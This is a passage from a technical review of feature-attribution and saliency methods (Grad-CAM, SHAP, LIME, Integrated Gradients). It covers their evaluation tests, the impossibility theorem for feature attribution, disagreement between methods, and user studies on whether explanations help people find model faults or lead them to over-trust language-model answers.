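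Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients cannot explain the low hit rates here, because Grad-CAM and HiResCAM are equivalent at the last layer of a ResNet. Earlier research found that one can predict the tumour type in this dataset from parts of the scans outside the tumour, so some of the maps that missed the tumour may have correctly shown what the model used.

In *Towards Transparent Diagnostics*, Kunwar and Dangol (2026) applied Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME to three images of blood cells from a malaria dataset. The methods highlighted similar areas in the two cells that the network classified correctly and different areas in the one it got wrong. Kunwar and Dangol suggest flagging such disagreements for further checks. This may be worth testing, but three cells are far too few to show that it works, and the methods can also disagree because they define a contribution differently.

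### Vision transformers

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers. Through attention, the model updates each patch's list with information from the other patches, weighting some more than others. These models have no convolutional feature maps, but one can arrange the lists in the patches' original grid and treat the numbers at each list position as a feature map. The Grad-CAM formulas then work as before.

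The choice of layer needs more care in vision transformers, many of which base their prediction on a separate "class token" that gathers information from the patches. After the last round of attention, the patches can no longer affect the score, so their gradients are zero and a heat map computed there is blank. Grad-CAM therefore has to use an earlier point in the network. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of how researchers adapt the method, treats the lack of an agreed procedure as a problem.

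Grad-CAM has nevertheless done well in some tests on transformers. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) used images of blood cells and breast ultrasound scans to compare it with gradient attention rollout, which combines attention and gradients across layers. Grad-CAM gave more precise heat maps, and they were most faithful when it was used with DINO, a transformer that learns from unlabelled images.

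Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared seven methods on a transformer that classified breast MRI scans. Grad-CAM beat HiResCAM on both deletion and insertion. In the tests by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues on convolutional networks, the order was the reverse:

| Model and images | Test | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, brain MRI | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.465 | 0.442 |
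| Convolutional, brain MRI | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.823 | 0.840 |
| Convolutional, photographs | Deletion | 0.361 | 0.341 |
| Convolutional, photographs | Insertion | 0.837 | 0.854 |
| Transformer, breast MRI | Deletion | 0.336 | 0.417 |
| Transformer, breast MRI | Insertion | 0.637 | 0.583 |

This means that HiResCAM's advantage may not carry over to transformers. It does not contradict Draelos and Carin's proof, because the proof does not apply to transformers.

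The results also depend on how one removes a patch. When Poolpol and colleagues painted patches black, the deletion scores (lower is better) were nearly equal, at 0.347 for Grad-CAM, 0.358 for HiResCAM and 0.355 for removing patches in random order. When they stopped the transformer from attending to the patches, the scores were 0.336 for Grad-CAM, 0.417 for HiResCAM and 0.512 for random order. Black patches probably make the scan so unlike the training images that the model's confidence falls no matter which patches are covered.

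Blocking attention therefore seems the better test, but the evidence comes from one transformer that was only 57% accurate on 116 test scans. Poolpol and colleagues say it is unclear whether the same ranking would hold for stronger models.

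## What can these scores fail to show even when they are computed correctly?

Explanation scores can have problems even when they are calculated exactly, without faults such as LIME's sampling noise or Grad-CAM's averaged gradients. For example, a user may not be able to tell from a correct SHAP score whether slightly increasing a feature's value would raise or lower the output.

Suppose three models each predict a patient's risk from body temperature alone. Between the temperatures in the table, each model follows a straight line.

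| Model | 37°C | 38°C | 39°C | 40°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Falling | 0 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Flat | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The patient's temperature is 39°C and the baseline is 37°C. Because temperature is the only feature, completeness requires its score to equal the output minus the baseline output, which is 6 for all three models. Yet a slightly higher temperature would raise the first model's output, lower the second's and leave the third's unchanged.

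### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that the problem extends to models with many features. Their theorem has three premises:

1. The class of possible models is moderately rich, so it includes models that differ near the instance as these three do. Neural networks easily meet this condition.
2. The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear means that if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores.
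3. The user wants to infer from the scores how the output responds when one feature changes near the instance.

The conclusion is that, in the worst case, the user does no better than someone guessing at random. Suppose the user has to decide whether the output rises with temperature. Sensitivity is the probability of answering "yes" when it does, and specificity is the probability of answering "no" when it doesn't. If we measure each on the model where the user does worst, then:

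specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and always answering "yes" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Both strategies reach the limit without using any explanation.

In the temperature example, a user who sees a score of 6 answers "yes" with some probability p. The rising and falling models both get this score, so the user is right about the rising model with probability p and about the falling model with probability 1 − p. Sensitivity is therefore at most p and specificity at most 1 − p.

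The same thing happens in larger models because these scores are linear in the model. The falling model is the rising model plus a correction of 0, +6, 0 and −6 at the four temperatures. The correction is zero at both the baseline and the instance, so Integrated Gradients and SHAP with a single baseline both give it a score of zero. Adding it to a model with 100 features therefore leaves all 100 scores unchanged. But near 39°C the correction lowers the output by 6 points per degree, which reverses the effect of temperature in any model whose output was rising more slowly than that.

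### What the theorem does and doesn't cover

The theorem covers SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which are complete and linear, but not the plain gradient, which isn't complete. At 39°C the gradient is +3, −3 and 0 for the three models, so the user can answer their question directly from it. But it is a poor guide to larger changes. In the falling model, extrapolating from the gradient predicts that cooling the patient to 37°C would raise the output by 6 points, but the output would actually fall by 6.

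LIME and Grad-CAM are not complete in general either. That puts them outside the theorem, but it is no evidence that they do better.

The theorem limits what users can infer from methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, but some recent papers misreport it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe it as a proof that the two properties "cannot coexist", although SHAP has both. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it as a proof that no method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties.

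How much this matters depends on how far the model is from a straight line. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, study methods that are complete and linear and give ignored features a score of zero. They show that, for smooth models, these methods' scores equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. Under a further continuity condition, the upper bound on this remainder shrinks to zero as the model becomes linear. In the rising model, the gradient times the distance is 3 × 2 = 6, which equals the score. In the falling model it is −6, and the bend at 38°C accounts for the other 12 points.

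Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the usual axioms are too restrictive and propose keeping only linearity. One version of their method scores a feature by its partial dependence at the instance's value. This version would not help with the temperature example, because it would again give all three models a score of 6.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the model repeatedly to solve it. For example, one can check whether the output rises with temperature by running the three models at 39.1°C, where they give 6.3, 5.7 and 6. Changing each of 100 features slightly, one at a time, takes only 101 runs, including one for the original instance.

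Running the model repeatedly on changed inputs can also help identify spurious features and support algorithmic recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a different decision. Bilodeau and colleagues report that, once the task is defined, repeated runs can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. The comparison favours repeated runs because they directly measure what the user wants to know, which is also the reason to use them. The user still has to choose which changes to try, and changing one feature alone can produce an unrealistic input, as it can in LIME and SHAP.

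One reply to the theorem is that it describes the worst case, proving that misleading models exist but not that they are common. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, an essay whose author also wrote a book on SHAP, argues that one harmful scenario is not enough reason to abandon a method. Showing that explanations do more harm than good overall would require a representative sample of their real uses, which the essay describes as infeasible to collect.

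According to the essay, a plot of many patients' SHAP scores also reproduces the shape of the model if the model is additive. For the falling model, patients at 37, 38, 39 and 40°C would have scores of 0, 9, 6 and 3, so the plot would show the fall, which is not visible from a single score. Such plots are harder to interpret when features interact.

Another reply is that SHAP was designed to divide credit for a prediction, not to forecast the effect of changes. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) distinguishes SHAP, which compares a prediction with a background distribution, from counterfactual explanations, which compare the instance with a specific alternative, such as the same applicant with a higher income. This is a good defence of SHAP's definition, but it also means that an applicant should not read a SHAP score as advice on what to change.

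### Do the scores depend on what the model learned?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some popular heat maps barely depend on the model. They replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers in stages (17 for Inception v3), working from the output back towards the input, and compared the maps before and after each stage. A map that stays the same throughout cannot explain what the network learned.

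| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Failed |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Outline of the object remained, but signs changed |

Guided Grad-CAM gets its fine detail from guided backpropagation, so it has the same fault. Selvaraju and colleagues judged Guided Grad-CAM partly by whether people could recognise an object in its pictures. But Adebayo and colleagues show that an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no network, produces strikingly similar pictures.

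Grad-CAM's pass was not clear-cut. On one of the similarity measures Adebayo and colleagues used, the structural similarity index (SSIM), Grad-CAM's maps for Inception stayed about as similar as those of the two methods that failed.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result because it multiplies an average gradient by the difference between each pixel and the baseline. For a white digit on a black background, with black as the baseline, this difference is zero everywhere except on the digit. The map therefore shows the digit's shape even if the gradients are random.

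In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks could only guess on new images. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have taken its map for a sensible explanation.

### Criticisms of the randomisation tests

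Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images may explain some of the failures. If an image contains only a digit, a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and so might a correct map for a random network. The maps would then look alike even if the method depended on the weights.

To avoid this, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a particular group of classes. Guided backpropagation passed the test because it highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one. The plain gradient also passed. The evidence is mostly example maps, but it is enough to show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned.

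*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that a useless method can pass these checks easily. A method that drew random noise would produce unrelated maps before and after randomisation, so its SSIM score would be close to the best possible. Gradients in many networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they do well.

Randomising only the later layers also leaves much of the network intact. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the patch cannot affect the output whatever the later layers do, so a faithful map should leave it blank before and after randomisation. Some networks, such as ResNets, have connections that let signals bypass the randomised layers. Binder and colleagues found that a ResNet's class scores before and after randomising one layer were still clearly correlated, so its explanations should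 be similar too.

They also found that guided backpropagation beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients in a test that covered parts of the image, although it ranked below both in the randomisation test. They accept that a good explanation should depend on the model's weights, but reject the randomisation test as a way to rank methods.

The argument about intact layers does not explain why guided backpropagation's maps stayed the same when every layer was random, but Yona and Greenfeld's argument might. A failure on images of single objects is therefore a reason to suspect that a method ignores the model, but does not prove it. A pass is weak evidence because noise can also pass.

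Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists a later version that averages the results over noisy copies of the input. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies the test to 565 images but leaves out SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues. The paper includes LIME and Kernel SHAP, whose maps became completely uniform on a fully randomised ResNet-50. This is the correct explanation, because the network's output no longer depended on the image patches.

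The choice of similarity measure can still decide the result of a randomisation test. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomising the last three layers of VGG-16 left the maps of a new method, SplitLRP, almost unchanged on two measures (similarities of about 1.00 and 0.99), but the similarity on SSIM was only about 0.45 to 0.56. *GeoXplain* (2026), which explains a weather model's forecasts, treats passing the test as necessary for trusting an explanation but not as proof that it is scientifically valid.

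### When methods disagree

Methods that pass such tests can still give different explanations of the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used these methods. Twenty-two said they almost always applied more than one method to a prediction, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. Nearly all of them expected the scores to differ between methods. They counted methods as disagreeing when the top features, their order or their signs differed.

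Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose one method ranks the top words in an email as "prize", "invoice", "urgent", and another as "invoice", "urgent", "prize". Feature agreement, the share of top features that appear in both lists, is 1. Rank agreement, the share that appear in the same position in both, is 0.

One study compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods and found that they often disagreed. For a network that classified news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For images, agreement depended on which features the methods scored. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored the same patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored individual pixels and had a correlation of 0.001. LIME's instability between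 runs is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement, because the study used enough samples that more would have made little difference.

Some measures are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. One dataset described criminal defendants using seven features, and Krishna and colleagues compared the top five. Any two lists of five from seven features must share at least three, and random lists would have an average feature agreement of 0.71, so a fairly high score would mean very little.

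Methods can give different scores for the same feature and all be correct by their own definitions. For the patient with fever and cough, fever's score was −3 when we removed it, −0.85 under LIME with a σ of 1, and +1 under SHAP with a healthy baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that asking which method is correct is usually "ill-posed", because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. But a specific task can determine which score to use. If a doctor wants to know how the model's score would change without the fever, the removal score of −3 gives the answer, an increase of 3, and the other two scores do not.

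### How people choose between explanations

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations for the defendant data to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient × input in 7.0%. Their most common reasons were that a method had better theory or was more recent (33%), that its explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). None of these reasons shows that an explanation is faithful, and choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones.

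Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. About half used personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no clear way to decide. Only two suggested measuring something like fidelity. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses described arbitrary rules or no solution, but that is only 12 people.

Measuring fidelity may not settle a disagreement between methods either. A study by He and colleagues compared explanations of why a model flagged a piece of computer code as vulnerable. One method gave a particular function name a positive score, another gave it a negative score, and a third gave it almost none. In a second example, the researchers deleted the 20% of words that a method ranked highest. The model's confidence fell from 100% to about 28% for both the gradient and Integrated Gradients, but deleting random words lowered it to 12%,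 which made the random choice the best explanation by this test.

He and colleagues propose tests that avoid damaging the input. In one, they add a pattern to the images, train a network to respond to it, and check whether the explanations highlight the pattern more as the network learns to use it. In one example, the correlation between the network's use of the pattern and the explanations' emphasis on it was 0.98 for the gradient and 0.61 for LIME. The added pattern provides a known answer to compare the explanations with, but a method that finds an artificial pattern may do less well on the features a network learns from ordinary data.

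*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This could make a model easier to explain, but methods that agree can still give unfaithful explanations, since they can share the same fault. Such training also cannot resolve a disagreement between methods about a model already in use.

### When retraining changes the ranking

Even a single method can give different scores if developers retrain the model. Caraker and colleagues describe a credit model with two correlated features, income and debt-to-income ratio. Training it with different random seeds can produce equally good models, some of which rely more on income and others on the ratio.

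They prove that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. A ranking that follows each model changes between models, so one that stays the same must be wrong about some of them unless it declares a tie. They checked the proof by computer and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

Their remedy is to average SHAP importance over at least 25 retrained models and report ties where the order is uncertain. This is sensible for someone who wants to know which features matter in the data. It is less useful to a refused applicant, because only one of those models made the decision and the average may not describe it. The rankings also measure importance over a whole dataset, so the 68% does not show how often an individual applicant's explanation would change.

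### Misleading explanations by design

A developer can also build a model for which standard methods give misleading explanations. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023) points out that a lender may have little reason to reveal why it refused a loan, since applicants could then change just enough to be approved. It also reports the argument that guarantees of good explanations have little value in such cases, because methods like SHAP and LIME can explain the same prediction very differently. The lender could choose whichever explanation suits it, and an applicant who cannot run the model could not check it.

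## Do these explanations help people find faults in models?

Explanations of single predictions have helped people find faults in models, mainly when the fault involved something visible and recognisable, such as snow in a photograph. They have helped much less when the fault was invisible or nobody suspected it. Even people who noticed something wrong in an explanation did not always reject the model.

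### Early successes

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME with a classifier they had deliberately made faulty. They trained it to distinguish wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw LIME's explanations of the same predictions and answered again.

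| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is fairly good evidence that the explanations made the fault easier to see. But almost half the students had thought of snow without any explanation, and no control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look.

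Ribeiro and colleagues also asked people with no training in machine learning to repair the newsgroup classifier, which scored far worse on new web pages than on its test set. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk read explanations of ten messages, each explanation listing ten words, and marked the words the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted those words and retrained the classifier. Ten workers produced ten classifiers in the first round, five new workers then cleaned each of those, and a third round brought the number to 250.

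Average accuracy on the web pages rose, even though the workers did not know the pages existed. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work per classifier. Workers removed an average of 200 words when SP-LIME chose the messages and 157 when the messages were random, and the classifiers improved more with SP-LIME. The workers largely agreed on which words to remove, with 174 of the 200 chosen by at least half of them. However, no group worked from a plain list of common words in the messages, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement depended on LIME.

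Selvaraju and colleagues found an unplanned fault in their doctor and nurse classifier, a VGG-16 network trained on 250 pictures of each profession from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but scored only 82% on a separate test set. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hair, which suggested that it was using gender. They then checked the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. A rule that called every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would have been right for about 86% of these pictures.

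After male nurses and female doctors were added to the training set, with the number of pictures per class kept the same, the retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test set. The heat maps had suggested that the original network was relying on gender, and a count of the men and women in the training pictures supported this. A list of the network's mistakes might have suggested it too, because the network had labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors.

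In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether people could tell a stronger network from a weaker one when both gave the same correct answer. The stronger network was VGG-16, with a mean average precision of 79.1 on the task, and the weaker was AlexNet, an older network that scored 69.2. For each photograph, 54 online workers compared one explanation image from each network and rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to +2, with positive scores favouring VGG-16. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation alone.

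The workers preferred the better network, VGG-16, but it is unclear why. Guided backpropagation did nearly as well as Guided Grad-CAM, and both later failed the 2018 weight-randomisation tests. The workers may have chosen VGG-16 because its design produces neater pictures, and a comparison of only two networks cannot rule this out.

### Finding shortcuts by grouping heat maps

Looking at heat maps one at a time is slow and can miss a shortcut that affects only some images. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) automated part of the search for such shortcuts. It used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the model's output among the units of each earlier layer in turn, back to the pixels.

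An older type of image classifier, called a Fisher vector classifier, recognised horses about as well as a neural network did. Its heat maps highlighted the lower left corner of some photographs, where a line of text named the source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag. Cutting it out greatly weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". These two checks are stronger evidence than the heat maps because they changed the suspected cause and measured the effect.

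To search a whole dataset, Lapuschkin and colleagues computed a heat map for every image in a class, used a clustering algorithm to group similar maps, and looked at examples from each group. They call this spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. For the horse pictures it found four groups:

- maps that highlighted a horse and rider
- maps that highlighted a source tag on an upright picture
- maps that highlighted a source tag on a wide picture
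- maps that highlighted hurdles and other signs of horse riding

SpRAy also found a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes. The network accepted only square images, so they had padded the borders of images that weren't square. In aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

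Nobody had to suspect the padding before running the analysis, which is an advantage over checking for known faults. But someone still had to look at the group and realise that blue borders were a bad reason to predict "aeroplane".

### Which faults show up in a heat map

All the successes above involve shortcuts in the training data, but models can go wrong in other ways. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) divided faults into those in the training data, those in the model and those in the inputs the model receives in use. They then created examples of each and tested up to 15 attribution methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP.

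| Where the fault is | Example | Did attributions reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Every bird on a sky background, every dog on bamboo | Yes |
| Training data | Wrong labels on 10% of the images | Not reliably |
| Model | Some learned weights reset to random values | Only with some methods |
| Inputs in use | Images of a kind the model never saw in training | Often not by eye |

For the first fault, they trained a network on birds and dogs with these backgrounds. The network then classified pictures of the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the shortcut. They compared each method's heat maps with a reference based on the same background without an animal. SSIM scores, where 1 means identical, ranged from 0.78 for Kernel SHAP to 0.98. A stricter reference assigned the maximum value to every part of the background and zero to the animal. Against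 this reference, thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08.

The methods were much worse at revealing wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues compared the heat map for a training image when its label was correct with the map for the same image after they had retrained the network with a wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. This is not very surprising, because a heat map only scores parts of the image, not its label, and a network trained to classify a particular dog as a bird may still rely on the part of the image that shows the dog.

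Tracing a prediction back to the training data may work better for this kind of fault. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) link a prediction to specific regions of specific training images. They report that this identifies harmful training examples that cause misclassifications, as well as shortcuts based on small patches that ordinary attributions miss.

For the last fault, Adebayo and colleagues gave pictures of clothes to networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet. Many of the heat maps looked like those from a network trained on clothes. For example, the gradient method's maps for the digit network and the clothes network had a similarity of 0.70, but the correlation between their pixel rankings was about 0.001. Someone who looked only at the maps could easily have missed that the network had been trained for a different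 task.

They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and heat maps from one of three methods, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings for three of the models.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
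|---|---|---|---|
| No known fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The participants rejected the model with wrong labels most firmly, although the heat maps were of little use for detecting that fault. Most said they relied on the predictions, and anyone who knows dogs can easily spot a wrong breed. They also relied on the predictions when they rejected models with reset weights or unfamiliar breeds. Most participants said the heat maps for the model that used the background did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended that model.

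Adebayo and colleagues caution that these results may depend on the task. People who can't judge the predictions themselves, such as patients looking at X-rays, might pay more attention to the heat maps.

### Faults that nobody suspects

The researchers in these tests knew which fault to look for, but an engineer who receives a finished model usually does not. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that uses a hospital's tag on the X-ray to detect knee arthritis. If the engineer looks only at X-rays without the tag, no heat map can highlight the tag.

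Researchers trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays or recognise dog breeds while relying on one of three signals: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to an image changed the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

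When the images contained the tag, the heat maps for faulty networks highlighted it. For hand X-rays, the similarity between these heat maps and a map of the tag alone ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 across methods. All the methods performed poorly on the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there.

Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps from faulty and normal networks on images without the tag, to imitate an engineer who does not know about it. The similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42 for three of the methods and between 0.64 and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown signal. But by their own rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean only weak similarity, so many of the maps did differ. The difference would be of little use to an engineer who has no normal network to compare with the faulty one.

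The heat maps also produced false positives. On images with the tag, maps from normal networks had a similarity of at least 0.41 to a map of the tag alone, and as high as 0.81 for dog breeds. An engineer could therefore wrongly conclude that a network relied on the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or only the model's predictions:

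- SmoothGrad heat maps
- scores from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example images
- the training images with the most influence on the prediction

The table gives the median willingness to recommend the model, again from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
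|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, the explanations lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, but none led people to clearly reject it. With a warning, only TCAV brought the rating below the middle of the scale. TCAV tests one named concept at a time, so someone has to think of the tag before testing for it.

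Adebayo and colleagues therefore recommend using attributions to confirm a suspicion about a visible signal. The user should take images that contain the signal and explain the score for the class that the signal is supposed to predict.

### Why the results differ

Differences in what people had to notice help reconcile the favourable and unfavourable studies. People can recognise snow, source tags and the word "Posting", which have nothing to do with the right answer. A blurred background is harder to recognise in a heat map, and a wrong label is not in the image at all. The doctor and nurse maps were somewhere in between. They highlighted hair and faces, which a doctor's photograph might reasonably contain, and the researchers had to work out that gender was the problem.

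*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives further evidence that a heat map's usefulness depends on what people can recognise in it. When the important regions looked alike in different classes, even faithful heat maps did not help people understand the model.

The studies also differed in how much they helped people suspect a fault. The husky study asked students how the classifier told the animals apart, which invited them to look for a pattern, and both of the classifier's mistakes fitted the snow rule. In the 2022 study, the warning led people with TCAV scores to rate the faulty model lower, but not people with SmoothGrad maps, so a warning is not always enough.

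The studies also measured different things. The husky study measured whether students named snow as a feature the model might be using, while the 2020 study measured whether participants would recommend a model for sale. Most participants in the 2020 study noticed that the heat maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, an insight similar to the husky students'. Some of them recommended the model anyway, perhaps because they thought it was good enough or were not sure what the heat map meant.

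### Does a more accurate explanation help more?

Better explanations should make faults easier to find, and some evidence suggests they do. A study by He and colleagues found that the methods that did best in its faithfulness tests were also better at detecting spurious correlations. But even a perfectly accurate heat map may not be enough for many people to find a model's faults.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each line contained one important section, a peak in one class and a valley in the other, among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heat map highlighted this section, but for some groups the researchers shifted the highlighting partly off target. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for another 20 without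 feedback, where guessing would average 50% correct.

| Share of the heat map on target | Average accuracy | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower with maps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct maps, but the difference between 85% and 100% could be due to chance. With fully correct maps, some people did very well and others did little better than guessing. Only 14 of 51 could describe the rule, although it was as simple as "peak or valley". The heat map showed only where to look, as a Grad-CAM map does.

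People were also poor judges of whether they had understood. Their ratings of the explanations were related to their own accuracy only when the maps were fully correct. This matters because users rarely know how accurate an explanation is.

To isolate the effect of the heat maps, the study had to make prior knowledge useless. An engineer who knows the data well might do better with the same maps.

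### Explanations and over-trust

An explanation can do harm if it makes people accept a wrong answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Baer and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with a model more often, whether or not it was right. Some remedies, such as making people think before they see the model's answer, reduced this over-reliance but did not make people better at deciding when to rely on the model. The paper also cites studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance and improved decisions.

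Much of the recent research concerns language models, which usually explain their answers in words. Unlike attributions, these explanations give reasons why the answer is correct, and those reasons may have nothing to do with how the model produced the answer.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and a language model's answers. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources also increased reliance on correct answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on incorrect ones. People also relied less on an incorrect answer when its explanation contradicted itself, although only 3 of the 12 explanations of incorrect answers did so.

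Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, also found that people valued being able to check a model's answers. Their 208 participants saw a language model's verdicts on factual claims and could open the documents behind each one. Participants most often named the documents as the most useful information, whether or not the model was right and whether or not it gave an explanation. Those who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the documents. The people most likely to over-trust the model may therefore be the least likely to check it.

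In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who could not easily check the answers they were judging. They gave high school graduates hard science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Each of the five groups had 25 people. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

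| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures only partly support this. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points. The reasoning trace raised acceptance of correct answers by almost 15 points but left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged.

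People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides, so this approach is worth testing further. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the improvement over no explanation was about seven judgements.

The participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the reasoning traces, even though DeepSeek R1 wrote the traces while working on the problems and a different model wrote the arguments afterwards.

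## What happens when the methods are applied to models that read or translate sequences?

A sequence model is a model whose input or output is an ordered series, such as the words of a sentence or the transactions in a bank account. LIME and SHAP explain predictions by removing parts of the input. This is harder with a sentence than with a table, because removing one word can change what the others mean. Suppose a classifier gives these scores for how positive a text is:

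| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.5 |
| not | 0.4 |
| bad | 0.1 |
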